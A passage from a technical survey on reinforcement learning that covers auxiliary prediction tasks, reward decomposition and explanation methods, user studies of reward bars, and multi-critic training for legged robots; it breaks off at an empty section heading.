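An auxiliary task is an extra problem that a neural network learns alongside its main one, in the hope that solving both will give the network better internal features. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known example, the UNREAL agent, which adds several auxiliary tasks to A3C. In one, the network predicts whether a reward is about to arrive. In another, it learns separate policies for changing the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible. On a set of three-dimensional maze games, UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as A3C.

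Each of UNREAL's pixel policies has something to maximise, as a drive does, but the agent never follows them. They influence its behaviour through the shared features, so an engineer could delete all of UNREAL's auxiliary outputs after training without changing what the agent does. By contrast, if a robot chose actions by adding the outputs of its value heads, deleting the damage head would mean that it no longer avoided scraping its paint.

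This deletion test separates auxiliary tasks from drives, but a prediction that triggers a response would also pass it, since the braking robot would crash without its impact prediction. A trigger and a drive differ when the usual response stops working. On an oily floor, a robot with a learned drive to avoid damage may discover that steering away works better than braking. The robot with a fixed response will keep braking, because its prediction determines when it acts but gives it no reason to try anything else.

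An agent can also learn predictions before they have any effect on its behaviour. Modayil and colleagues compare their robot's predictions to sensory preconditioning, in which an animal learns that one neutral stimulus predicts another, such as a light that comes before a tone. The animal's behaviour does not reveal this learning until the experimenter connects the prediction to a response, for example by pairing the tone with a shock.

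### Choosing what to predict

Even with 53 sensors, varying the policy and time scale produces millions of possible GVFs, most of them useless. An agent could choose which ones to learn. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) adjust the cumulants and discounts during training to make the resulting features more useful for the main task. In their experiments, these learned tasks produced better features than popular hand-designed tasks.

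Modayil and Abbas's agent chooses more simply, taking the inputs that best predict reward. Their test world is difficult because the agent's inputs arrive in a scrambled order and it has to work out which ones belong to the same copy of the game. Catching the ball in a copy earns a reward only when that copy's indicator is on, and the indicator is usually off. As the number of copies grew, the number of possible states grew exponentially, but the experience the agent needed grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. The agent reliably outperformed a conventional deep learning agent. However, the world contained the kind of structure that the method is designed to find, and Modayil and Abbas don't claim that it would scale well without such structure.

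Letting an agent choose its own predictions makes them harder for people to interpret. An engineer who sets a cumulant to motor current knows what the GVF predicts, but a cumulant that training has adjusted to improve a network's features may not correspond to any quantity people would recognize.

Deciding which predictions to keep is also hard. Sutton and colleagues treat a GVF as true to the extent that its estimates match the actual future totals, but Kearney, Koop and Pilarski argue in *What's a Good Prediction?* that accuracy and usefulness can conflict. Suppose the foraging robot is about to hit something at 10 moments out of every 1,000. A predictor that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 0.01. Another outputs 1 before all 10 collisions but also gives 20 false alarms, so its error is 0.02. The first predictor is more accurate but useless for braking, while the second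 would prevent every collision but cause some unnecessary stops. Kearney and colleagues suggest also looking at the agent's internal learning process, in particular how relevant each GVF's features are to what it predicts. This would show that the first predictor ignores its inputs, though an engineer would still have to test the brake.

### Gathering data for every prediction

A robot can perform only one action at a time, and the best action for improving one prediction may teach it nothing about another. Early systems mostly moved at random. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, introduced GVFExplorer, which learns how to behave in order to make all its predictions accurate. It estimates how much the outcome of each prediction varies after each action, and takes actions with more variable outcomes more often:

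$$\mu(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^2\, M_i(s,a)}$$

$\mu$ is the robot's policy, $\pi_i$ is the policy that prediction $i$ concerns, and $M_i$ is the variance of its outcome. If one prediction concerns always going left and has an outcome variance of 4, and another concerns always going right and has an outcome variance of 1, the square roots of the variances are 2 and 1, so the robot goes left two thirds of the time. The variances of the two estimates are then $4/(2/3) = 6$ and $1/(1/3) = 3$, for a total of 9. The total would be 10 if the robot divided its time equally.

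Jain and colleagues prove that, for lookup tables, each update to the policy reduces the total variance or leaves it unchanged. The practical algorithm has to estimate the variances as it runs. In tests on small grids and simulated robots, it had a lower total error than the comparison methods, including one that followed each prediction's policy in turn.

GVFExplorer's predictions do affect its behaviour, but in a way that could surprise an engineer. Suppose the foraging robot is learning to predict the damage it would suffer by driving along the ditch. Most trips cause a scrape and a few end in a fall, so the outcome varies a lot and GVFExplorer will send the robot there more often, whereas a drive to avoid damage would keep it away. The units also matter, as they did when engineers combined modules with different scales. If the engineer multiplies the damage signal by 10, its variance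 rises a hundredfold and its standard deviation tenfold, so the robot spends even more time at the edge. Jain and colleagues note that designers can give some predictions more weight than others, but they still have to choose the weights.

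## Explanations built from reward components, and tests of them on people

An engineer can see from a summed value estimate which action an agent prefers and by how much, but not why. If the agent has a value head for each reward channel, the engineer can compare two actions channel by channel. Researchers have found faults in agents this way. In experiments, such comparisons helped people describe what an agent was trying to achieve, but were less helpful for predicting its next action. The comparisons can also be wrong, often because of how the agent learned its value heads.

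### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, call such a comparison a reward difference explanation. If $Q^i(s,a)$ is the value that head $i$ gives action $a$, with any weight already included, the difference between actions $a$ and $b$ on that channel is

$$\Delta_i(s,a,b) = Q^i(s,a) - Q^i(s,b)$$

A positive difference is a reason to prefer $a$, and a negative one is a reason to prefer $b$. If the agent chooses by adding up its heads' values, the differences add up to its overall preference between $a$ and $b$.

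*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots from a tunnelling gopher. The agent earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state, it could move left with or without pressing the fire button.

| | Gopher head | Ground head | Total |
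|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| **Difference** | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The agent moved left. Firing was slightly better for filling holes, but the advantage of moving left on the gopher channel was more than eight times as large, so that channel alone accounts for the choice. Lu and colleagues infer that the agent was getting into position to hit the gopher and fill the hole together. It did earn both rewards in the next state they present, but the numbers don't show what it planned.

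Two channels are easy to read, but some agents have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward added up more than ten types. To shorten the list, they define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has a positive and a negative part. The total case against action $a$ is

$$d = \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i < 0} |\Delta_i|$$

The positive part, $\text{MSX}^+$, is the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than $d$. An engineer can find it by taking the positive differences from largest to smallest until their sum passes $d$. The negative part shows why $a$ needs all of those reasons. If

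$$v = \sum_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i \;-\; \min_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i$$

is what remains of the positive part without its smallest member, then $\text{MSX}^-$ is the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than $v$.

Suppose the foraging robot compares two routes on five channels, and the differences (first route minus second) are +6 for food, +4 for battery charge, +1 for time, −7 for damage and −1 for noise. The disadvantages of the first route add up to $d = 8$. Food alone is not enough to exceed this, but food and charge total 10, so they form the positive part. Without charge, the positive part would be only 6, which damage alone exceeds, so damage forms the negative part. The robot's engineer can read the explanation as "food and charge outweigh damage" and ignore the other two channels. In the Gopher example, both channels appear in the explanation,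 so it is no shorter than the full list.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. To guide learning, designers also add shaping rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. In a typical state near the pad, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine contained only the speed and distance rewards. They concluded that shaping rewards determined the policy almost entirely, which would worry a designer who cares about safe landings.

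A less worrying explanation is that the agent can recover from either action. Each head estimates the value of taking one action and then following the agent's usual policy. If a competent lander can make up for a missed engine burst on the next step, both actions lead to the same safe landing, and the crash head will give them nearly equal values however much the agent would lose by crashing. A difference explanation identifies what separates two actions in one state, which may not be what matters most to the agent overall. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent gives weight to crashing should look for states where one of the actions makes a crash much more likely.

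The separate heads also revealed a fault in training. Some channels in Lunar Lander contain only penalties, so their correct values are never positive, yet one agent's heads predicted large positive values for them. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, and bootstrapping had amplified them. If the critic had predicted only the sum of the channels, the other channels could have hidden the error. An engineer can automate the check for positive values in penalty-only channels without showing anyone an explanation.

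### Explaining choices with named predictions

People may want explanations in terms of quantities that aren't rewards, such as how far a spacecraft will tilt. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let a designer name such features and train a GVF to predict the future total of each one. The agent then computes the value of an action from these predictions alone:

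$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q_F(s,a)$ is the list of GVF predictions and $C$ is a neural network that combines them. The GVFs predict what will happen if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its own policy, so Lin and colleagues call them embedded self-predictions. Unlike UNREAL, this agent cannot choose an action without its extra predictions.

The GVFs learn only from errors in predicting their features, while the combining network learns from the reward error and leaves the GVFs unchanged. This separation helps keep each GVF's output matched to its label. If the reward error also adjusted the GVFs, training could turn the "tilt" output into whatever number best predicted reward, and the engineer would still see it labelled "tilt".

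The design is circular because the GVFs and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues prove that a lookup-table version still converges to the best policy, with GVFs as close as desired to the correct values. The proof requires that the features carry enough information about reward and that the agent update its learning targets infrequently enough.

If $C$ were a weighted sum, the contribution of each prediction to a preference would be its weight times the difference between the two actions. With a neural network the weight of one prediction can depend on the others, so Lin and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients. Let $x^a$ and $x^b$ be the GVF predictions for the two actions. The weight of prediction $i$ is its average effect on $C$ along a straight line from $x^b$ to $x^a$:

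$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x^b + \alpha(x^a - x^b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

With these weights, the contributions $\theta_i (x^a_i - x^b_i)$ add up exactly to the difference between the action values. The engineer can then shorten the list with a minimal sufficient explanation, as before.

For example, suppose the foraging robot values an action at its predicted food times its predicted charge. One action has predicted food of 4 and charge of 3, for a value of 12, and another has food of 2 and charge of 1, for a value of 2. Along the straight line between these predictions, food averages 3 and charge averages 2. Food contributes its difference times the average charge, $2 \times 2 = 4$, and charge contributes its difference times the average food, $2 \times 3 = 6$. These contributions add up to the difference in value of 10.

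Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its parts add up to the preference in this way, but more than one explanation can be sound. If the engineer changed the food prediction first and the charge prediction second, food would contribute 2 and charge 8, which also add up to 10. Integrated gradients are a reasonable convention for dividing the credit when predictions interact, but the robot's values don't determine a single correct division.

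The design reduced performance only slightly. Over ten training runs per game, agents using it learned about as well as standard deep Q-learning agents in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games. A network of the same shape that had to form its own 17 intermediate numbers consistently failed to learn. Lin and colleagues also checked the GVFs against simulations of the agents' futures and found that the errors were small by the end of training.

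In one Cart Pole state, the cart was near the right edge of the track and the agent correctly pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. When the experimenters mirrored the state, putting the cart near the left edge, the agent still pushed left, which would have sent the cart off the track. The explanation showed that its choice now depended mainly on the angle of the pole. In Tug of War, the agent lost a game to an unfamiliar opponent because it hardly defended its bottom base. The explanation showed that it valued saving money for an attack in the top lane more than defending the bottom one. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training. Both diagnoses are plausible, but Lin and colleagues had designed the system and chosen the examples themselves, and they left tests with other users to future work.

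### Reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations on 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. In their simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four objects on a map at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six reward channels, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

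Participants first predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with one of four displays:

- the action and score only
- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values
- reward bars, which show each head's value for each action
- both saliency maps and reward bars

After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in scores that each comparison accounts for, calculated from the F values and group sizes.

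| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% |
| Reward bars against no reward bars | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Saliency maps against no saliency maps | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% |

Reward bars therefore had a modest effect. The second row includes people who also saw saliency maps. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

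Two features of the study weaken even this result. The researchers randomly assigned displays to sessions rather than to individuals, but their analysis treated every participant as independent. If people in the same session influenced each other or shared some other advantage, the p values are too small. Participants also earned credit for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score. The researchers had introduced the reward bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so participants who saw them had already heard part of the answer. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen reward bars.

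The predictions are a better test, because participants could not earn credit by repeating the instructions. None of the groups became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and the best display varied from one decision to the next. At one decision, about two thirds of the few people who predicted correctly had seen reward bars. At another, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. The correct answer there depended on the value the agent placed on its own health, which some people who saw both displays had worked out.

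More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decision points, participants who saw both displays were the least accurate and those who saw neither were the most accurate. One participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some who saw both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. Using both displays also took more time than expected from the time each took alone. Participants who saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

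### Ranking an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports clearer benefits from reward bars in two online experiments. Participants saw several agents and judged which of two rewards each agent cared about more, or whether it was indifferent. The first experiment used a simulated motorway, with rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. The second used Ms. Pac-Man, with rewards for ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts, and a penalty for dying. After the researchers excluded inattentive or very fast participants, 127 people remained in the first experiment and 159 in the second.

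Each experiment had four groups. Two saw reward bars and two did not. Within each pair, one group saw randomly sampled situations and the other saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward.

Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both experiments, including when the situations were randomly sampled (p = 0.014 on the motorway and p < 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS helped people without reward bars in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway. Among people who had reward bars, it made no significant overall difference in either experiment.

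Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helped when an agent's priorities were close. The table gives the share of correct answers about two such agents. The motorway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the Ms. Pac-Man agent slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills.

| | Motorway | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS | 55% | 31% |
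| Reward bars and random situations | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS only | 26% | 30% |
| Random situations only | 18% | 12% |

No group beat chance on the Ms. Pac-Man question, where guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. In the motorway environment, reward bars had a large effect. The further gain from HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the top two groups overlap widely (41–69% and 34–54%).

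People shown reward bars gave more correct answers than people who watched videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, but were no more confident or satisfied. This is a good reason to discount studies that only ask people whether they like an explanation.

The bars were not the only difference between the groups, because people with reward bars saw still images while the others watched short videos. The task also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because participants had to rank the agent's rewards and the bars showed a value for each one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had worked out the correct rankings partly by examining the same kind of values that the bars displayed. A participant could therefore score well by reading the bars correctly, even if the bars misrepresented how the agent would behave.

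That possibility applies to Septon and colleagues' agents, which had separate-policy heads, as in HRA. The bars therefore showed what each reward would be worth to an agent that pursued only that reward. The experiments are good evidence that people without training can read reward bars, but they don't show that people who read them understand what the agent will do.

### When the bars misdescribe the agent

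Juozapaitis and colleagues measured how misleading such heads can be. They built a small grid world with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster, so that they could calculate the correct value of every channel under the agent's current policy. The predictions of HRA's heads were far from these values throughout training. Just below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended, an example of the endless waiting that separate-policy heads can cause. Its reward bars showed predicted reward from both the treasure and some gold, although it collected neither from there.

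Heads trained with Sarsa all describe the same policy, but it may not be the one the agent follows after training. Anderson and colleagues' agent used Sarsa, so its heads learned values for a policy that still explored and sometimes attacked its own side at random. After training, the agent stopped exploring and appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Yet its reward bars still showed heavy predicted losses from friendly damage, often even for attacks on enemies. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed this "paranoia". They had found something odd in the agent's values, but anyone who read the bars as a forecast would have expected losses that did not occur.

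Exploring less during training would not solve the problem, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn how bad they are. They recommend a version of Q-learning in which all the heads bootstrap from the action with the highest total:

$$y^i = r^i + \gamma\, Q^i(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q^j(s',a')$$

The agent can explore freely, but every head learns about the policy the agent will follow when exploration stops. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with lookup tables, each head converges to the correct value for its own channel under the best overall policy. In the grid world, the heads of the neural version and the Sarsa heads both came very close to the correct values. Since the total is also correct, this method has no theoretical drawback for an engineer who wants to show the bars to people.

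Actor-critic agents raise a different difficulty, because the actor chooses the actions but the explanation comes from the critic's value estimates. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to add separate value estimates to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, to help engineers diagnose failures in learning. Suppose the critic's heads rate the detour 3 points higher overall, but the actor still takes the short route, because it hasn't yet adjusted to the critic's estimates or because its network can't represent the better choice. The bars would then explain a decision that the robot didn't make. An engineer can check for this by counting how often the actor's most probable action is also the one the critic rates highest. Changing a head's output after training doesn't test the explanation, because it doesn't affect the actor's choices.

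A head can also predict its channel well for reasons that don't match its label. Lu and colleagues examined the ground head of a Gopher agent just after it had filled a hole. A saliency map highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because the agent has earned a reward. Saliency maps can mislead, though, and Lu and colleagues cite a study of the game Breakout in which the highlighted areas didn't matter in the way people had assumed. If the head did rely on the scoreboard, hiding the score might change its predictions even though the holes and the gopher stayed where they were.

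Lu and colleagues' own method, R-Mask, trains only on the total reward, so it learns both how to split the reward into components and which areas of the screen matter for each. The researchers labeled the components "gopher" and "ground" afterwards, by inspecting what each had learned. To test whether the selected areas were enough to explain the agent's choices, they compared its decisions with and without the rest of the screen. The agent chose the same action about 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and power pills often looked alike, perhaps because the agent can only eat a ghost after eating a power pill.

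A simpler test shows what can go wrong when training checks only the total. An agent looks for treasure and avoids a monster, with a reward of 2 for reaching the treasure and -2 for meeting the monster. In one state, the treasure is to the agent's right and the monster is to its left.

| R-Mask's predicted reward | Treasure part | Monster part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (correct: 2 and 0) | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
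| Down (correct: 0 and 0) | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 |
| Left (correct: 0 and −2) | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 |

The totals are fairly accurate, but in every row the treasure part is nearly 0.3 too high and the monster part is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. These errors largely cancel, so training on the total does little to correct them. An engineer who read the bars for going down would think the agent expected a little treasure and a little danger, when neither was there. Comparing two actions removes most of the error. Going right beats going down by 2.008 on treasure and loses by 0.028 on danger, close to the correct differences of 2 and 0. This is a practical reason to show differences rather than raw values when an agent has learned its own split.

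### Splitting value by time

Even an accurate set of reward bars leaves out when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the values are 3.26 and 3.52. These numbers are close, but the futures behind them are very different. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, predicts the discounted reward on each of the next few steps:

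| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone goes down because the coins come sooner. Without discounting, the two routes would be equally good.

The network learns each step's reward from its own prediction one step later. The reward it predicts five steps ahead should match, after discounting, the reward it predicts four steps ahead once the next action has been taken. The last output covers all reward beyond the chosen horizon. Towers and colleagues found that, as with R-Mask, training on the total alone did not work. The outputs did not converge to the correct reward for each step, so each output had to be trained on its own error.

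Predicting 30 separate steps requires 31 outputs for each action. An engineer can look further ahead without a larger network by having each output cover several steps, but the predictions are then less precise about when a reward will come. Towers and colleagues tested different settings on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They started from existing agents and trained new networks to match them, and the new agents came close to the originals' scores. However, the explanations describe the new agents, and two agents with similar scores may act differently in a particular state. An engineer who wants to understand the original would have to check that the new one makes the same choices.

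Each prediction is also an average. If the foraging robot will find food worth 10 on either its third or its fifth step, with equal probability, the chart will show 5 on each (before discounting). A person could easily misread this as a prediction of two small meals. Towers and colleagues note that in some environments the chart can reveal how confident the agent is. For example, if every reward is worth 1, a prediction of 0.5 before discounting must mean an even chance of a reward.

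An agent could divide its value by both channel and time. With a common discount, the same algebra gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\left[r^i_{t+k+1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Towers and colleagues leave this combination to future work. It would distinguish food now from food later and damage now from damage later, but five channels and 30 steps would need 155 outputs per action. The problems with the combined display in Anderson and colleagues' study suggest that people would need a much shorter summary. In a related approach, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explain an action through the sequence of outcomes the agent can expect after it.

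### Putting the numbers into words

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, used a language model to answer questions about a robot's choices from its reward components. The simulated arm had to pick up cubes rather than bowls, in a set order of colours. It had one value head for shape and another for colour. The researchers gave the language model a description of the task and the heads' values for three possible choices. When a person asked why the robot preferred a blue cube to a red one, the model's answer was that the blue cube had a higher colour value. This was correct, since the colour values were 0.557 for the blue cube and 0.017 for the red one.

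The language model didn't observe the robot's decision process, so its answers can only be as accurate as the numbers it receives. For example, the sample prompt lists a shape value of 0.516 for the chosen cube and 0.426 for another blue cube, but gives the difference as −0.09 instead of +0.09. A person who asked about those two cubes could get a fluent answer saying that shape counted against the chosen cube, when it counted in its favor. A program could catch this mistake before the model answers by checking that the differences add up to the gap between the totals.

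TalkToAgent (2025) has the language model write the decomposition itself. This could save engineers a lot of work when a reward function is long and no one has divided it into channels. The same kind of check can confirm that the new channels add up to the original reward. A person still has to read each channel's definition before trusting its bar, because the check can't show whether a channel labelled "safety" contains everything the engineer would count as safety.

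## Reports from engineers who train with several critics

Engineers who train agents with several critics, or with several value heads on one critic, often report how it went. These reports can show that a design works on a real robot, or that someone found a fault by looking at the separate values. They are weaker evidence that separating the values caused the success, because designers usually test their own systems, few people publish their failures, and a new controller often differs from the old one in several ways. The most informative reports therefore describe tests that remove one change at a time and measure the effect.

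### Adding value heads to an actor-critic agent

James MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI describe a general method in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They give the critic one output per reward channel and train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using only that channel's reward. They add up the weighted outputs before improving the actor. The outputs are shared-policy heads, so their weighted sum is the ordinary value.

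The researchers applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Their version, SAC-D, treats this bonus as one more reward channel. A simple implementation performed clearly worse than SAC, so they made two corrections.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. Suppose one critic predicts 6 for food and −2 for damage, while the other predicts 5 and −0.5. The totals are 4 and 4.5, so SAC would use 4. Taking the lower estimate on each channel would give $5 - 2 = 3$, which is below both totals. SAC-D avoids this by taking all its values from the critic with the lower total.

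The second concerns the network that the heads share, because an update that improves one head can make another worse. MacGlashan and colleagues used CAGrad, which adjusts each update to favour the head that would otherwise improve least. With both corrections, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall on eight simulated tasks, though its scores varied more. It was also much slower. On one walking task, SAC-D with CAGrad made 26 updates per second, compared with 174 for SAC.

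Without CAGrad, SAC-D did badly on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. Episodes in this task rarely end early, so the heads had few early endings to learn from and made large errors on them. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC was less affected because positive and negative rewards partly cancel when summed. The extra corrections that separate heads receive can therefore destabilise learning as well as speed it up.

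### Measuring a channel's influence

A head can output a large value without affecting the agent's choice. For example, if the foraging robot will end up with the same charge whichever way it steers, the charge head can output 100 and have no effect on the steering. The reward influence metric estimates how much the action would change if the engineer removed a channel.

Let $Q_{\neg i}$ be the total value without channel $i$. Ideally, the engineer would find the best action with and without the channel and measure the distance between them. This is slow and sensitive to noise when actions are continuous, like motor torques. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore compare the slopes of the two totals at the action $a$ that the actor prefers:

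$$I_i(s) = \big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert = \big\lVert w_i \nabla_a Q^i(s,a) \big\rVert$$

The second form follows because the totals differ only by $w_i Q^i$. Dividing by the sum over all channels gives each channel's share of the influence.

This shortcut can mislead. Suppose the robot is choosing a speed $a$, the food head's value is $-4(a-5)^2$ and the damage head's is $-a^2$. The total is highest at a speed of 4. The robot would drive at 5 without the damage channel and stop without the food channel, so removing food changes the speed four times as much. But at a speed of 4 the slopes are +8 and −8, so the metric gives each channel a share of one half. Any two channels get equal shares once the actor has found the best action, unless that action is at the motors' limit. An engineer who needs to know what the robot would do without a channel should recalculate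 the best action with that channel removed, at least in a few important states.

The metric was still informative on tasks with more channels. In an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward usually had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence twice, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck and stood still. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found by comparing actions channel by channel.

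### Three faults and their repairs

MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools to find a fault in an environment, a fault in a critic and a problem with a reward.

In Lunar Lander, most heads predicted their channels well, but the landing head's prediction stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen as the reward drew nearer. The engineers found that the simulator waits many steps before it gives the landing reward. Nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so it couldn't predict how much longer the reward would take. They added an input that measures the time since the lander stopped moving, and the predictions improved. A single critic trained on the summed reward could have shown a similar plateau, but the engineers would have had to work out which of nine rewards caused it.

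The critic's crash head sometimes predicted a positive value, a fault that Juozapaitis and colleagues had also seen. Forcing its predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the lander's performance.

On the obstacle course, the robot could get stuck early in training by learning to stand still. A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks, so the penalty for falling had the most influence at first, and the forward head predicted almost no progress. The engineers started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, this significantly increased how far the robot walked in the early stages.

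These examples show that separate values can help an engineer find a specific fault. They don't show how much time this saves, because nobody compared engineers who had the tools with engineers who didn't. MacGlashan and colleagues also note that SAC-D eventually learned good policies on both tasks without any of the repairs.

### The multi-critic recipe in robotics

Robotics engineers use several critics mainly to improve training. Most use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that collects a batch of experience, makes actions with positive advantages more probable, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO's critics normally estimate $V(s)$ rather than $Q(s,a)$, so engineers can't use them to compare two actions directly or to compute the influence metric.

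The usual recipe begins by sorting the rewards into groups, such as walking and arm movement. The engineer trains a critic for each group and uses it to calculate that group's advantages. The next step is to normalise each group's advantages over the batch, by subtracting their mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and then add the results:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_i \frac{A^i_t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

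This helps when one reward is dense, arriving at nearly every step, and another is sparse. Suppose a robot makes five attempts at a stride. A dense reward for keeping the right speed gives advantages with a standard deviation of 20. A sparse reward gives 1 for hitting a foothold, and only the first attempt hits it, so the advantages on that channel have a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Attempt | Speed advantage | Foothold advantage | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
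|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0.8 | −0.46 | **1.5** |
| 2 | 30 | −0.2 | **1.50** | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −30 | −0.2 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

If the engineer adds before normalising, the only attempt that hit the foothold counts as worse than average, and the robot becomes less likely to repeat it. If the engineer normalises first, that attempt counts as the best of the five.

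As with running normalisation, the drawback is that the weights change without anyone choosing them. In this batch, a foothold point counts 50 times as much as a speed point. If one group's advantages later shrink to little more than noise, normalisation will amplify that noise. Engineers can also set a weight for each group. *PUMA* (2026), which describes a four-legged robot that learns parkour, gives tracking a weight of 3, footholds 1.5 and regularisation 1. Language model developers have also adopted the idea of normalising each reward before adding them together, as in *GDPO* (2026).

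### Walking while moving an arm

In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm, using separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of footsteps. The controller receives twist commands, which specify the hand's linear and angular velocity, or how fast it should move and turn. Walking and reaching conflict because walking is most efficient with a level body, while leaning extends the arm's reach.

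In simulation, Vijayan and colleagues multiplied all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10. A robot with a single critic learned only the job with the larger rewards, while the multi-critic robot still learned both. Normalisation almost guarantees this result, because multiplying a group's rewards by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, and the two cancel. The test shows that engineers can skip some of the tuning, but not that three critics are better than one critic with well-chosen weights. According to *APEX* (2025), using separate critics for style and task also made a legged robot less sensitive to reward weights.

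On the real robot, the hand stayed on average within about 2 cm of a straight path, 2 to 3.5 cm of a circle, and 5 to 7 cm of a wide semicircle. Its speed was less accurate, with typical velocity errors ranging from about 60% to more than 200% of the commanded speed. In simulation, the controller followed paths more closely than several alternatives, but it differed from them in more than its critics. The hardware trials show that multi-critic training can produce a controller that works outside a simulator, but they didn't include a single-critic version, so they don't show how much the extra critics contributed.

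### When channels push the actor in opposite directions

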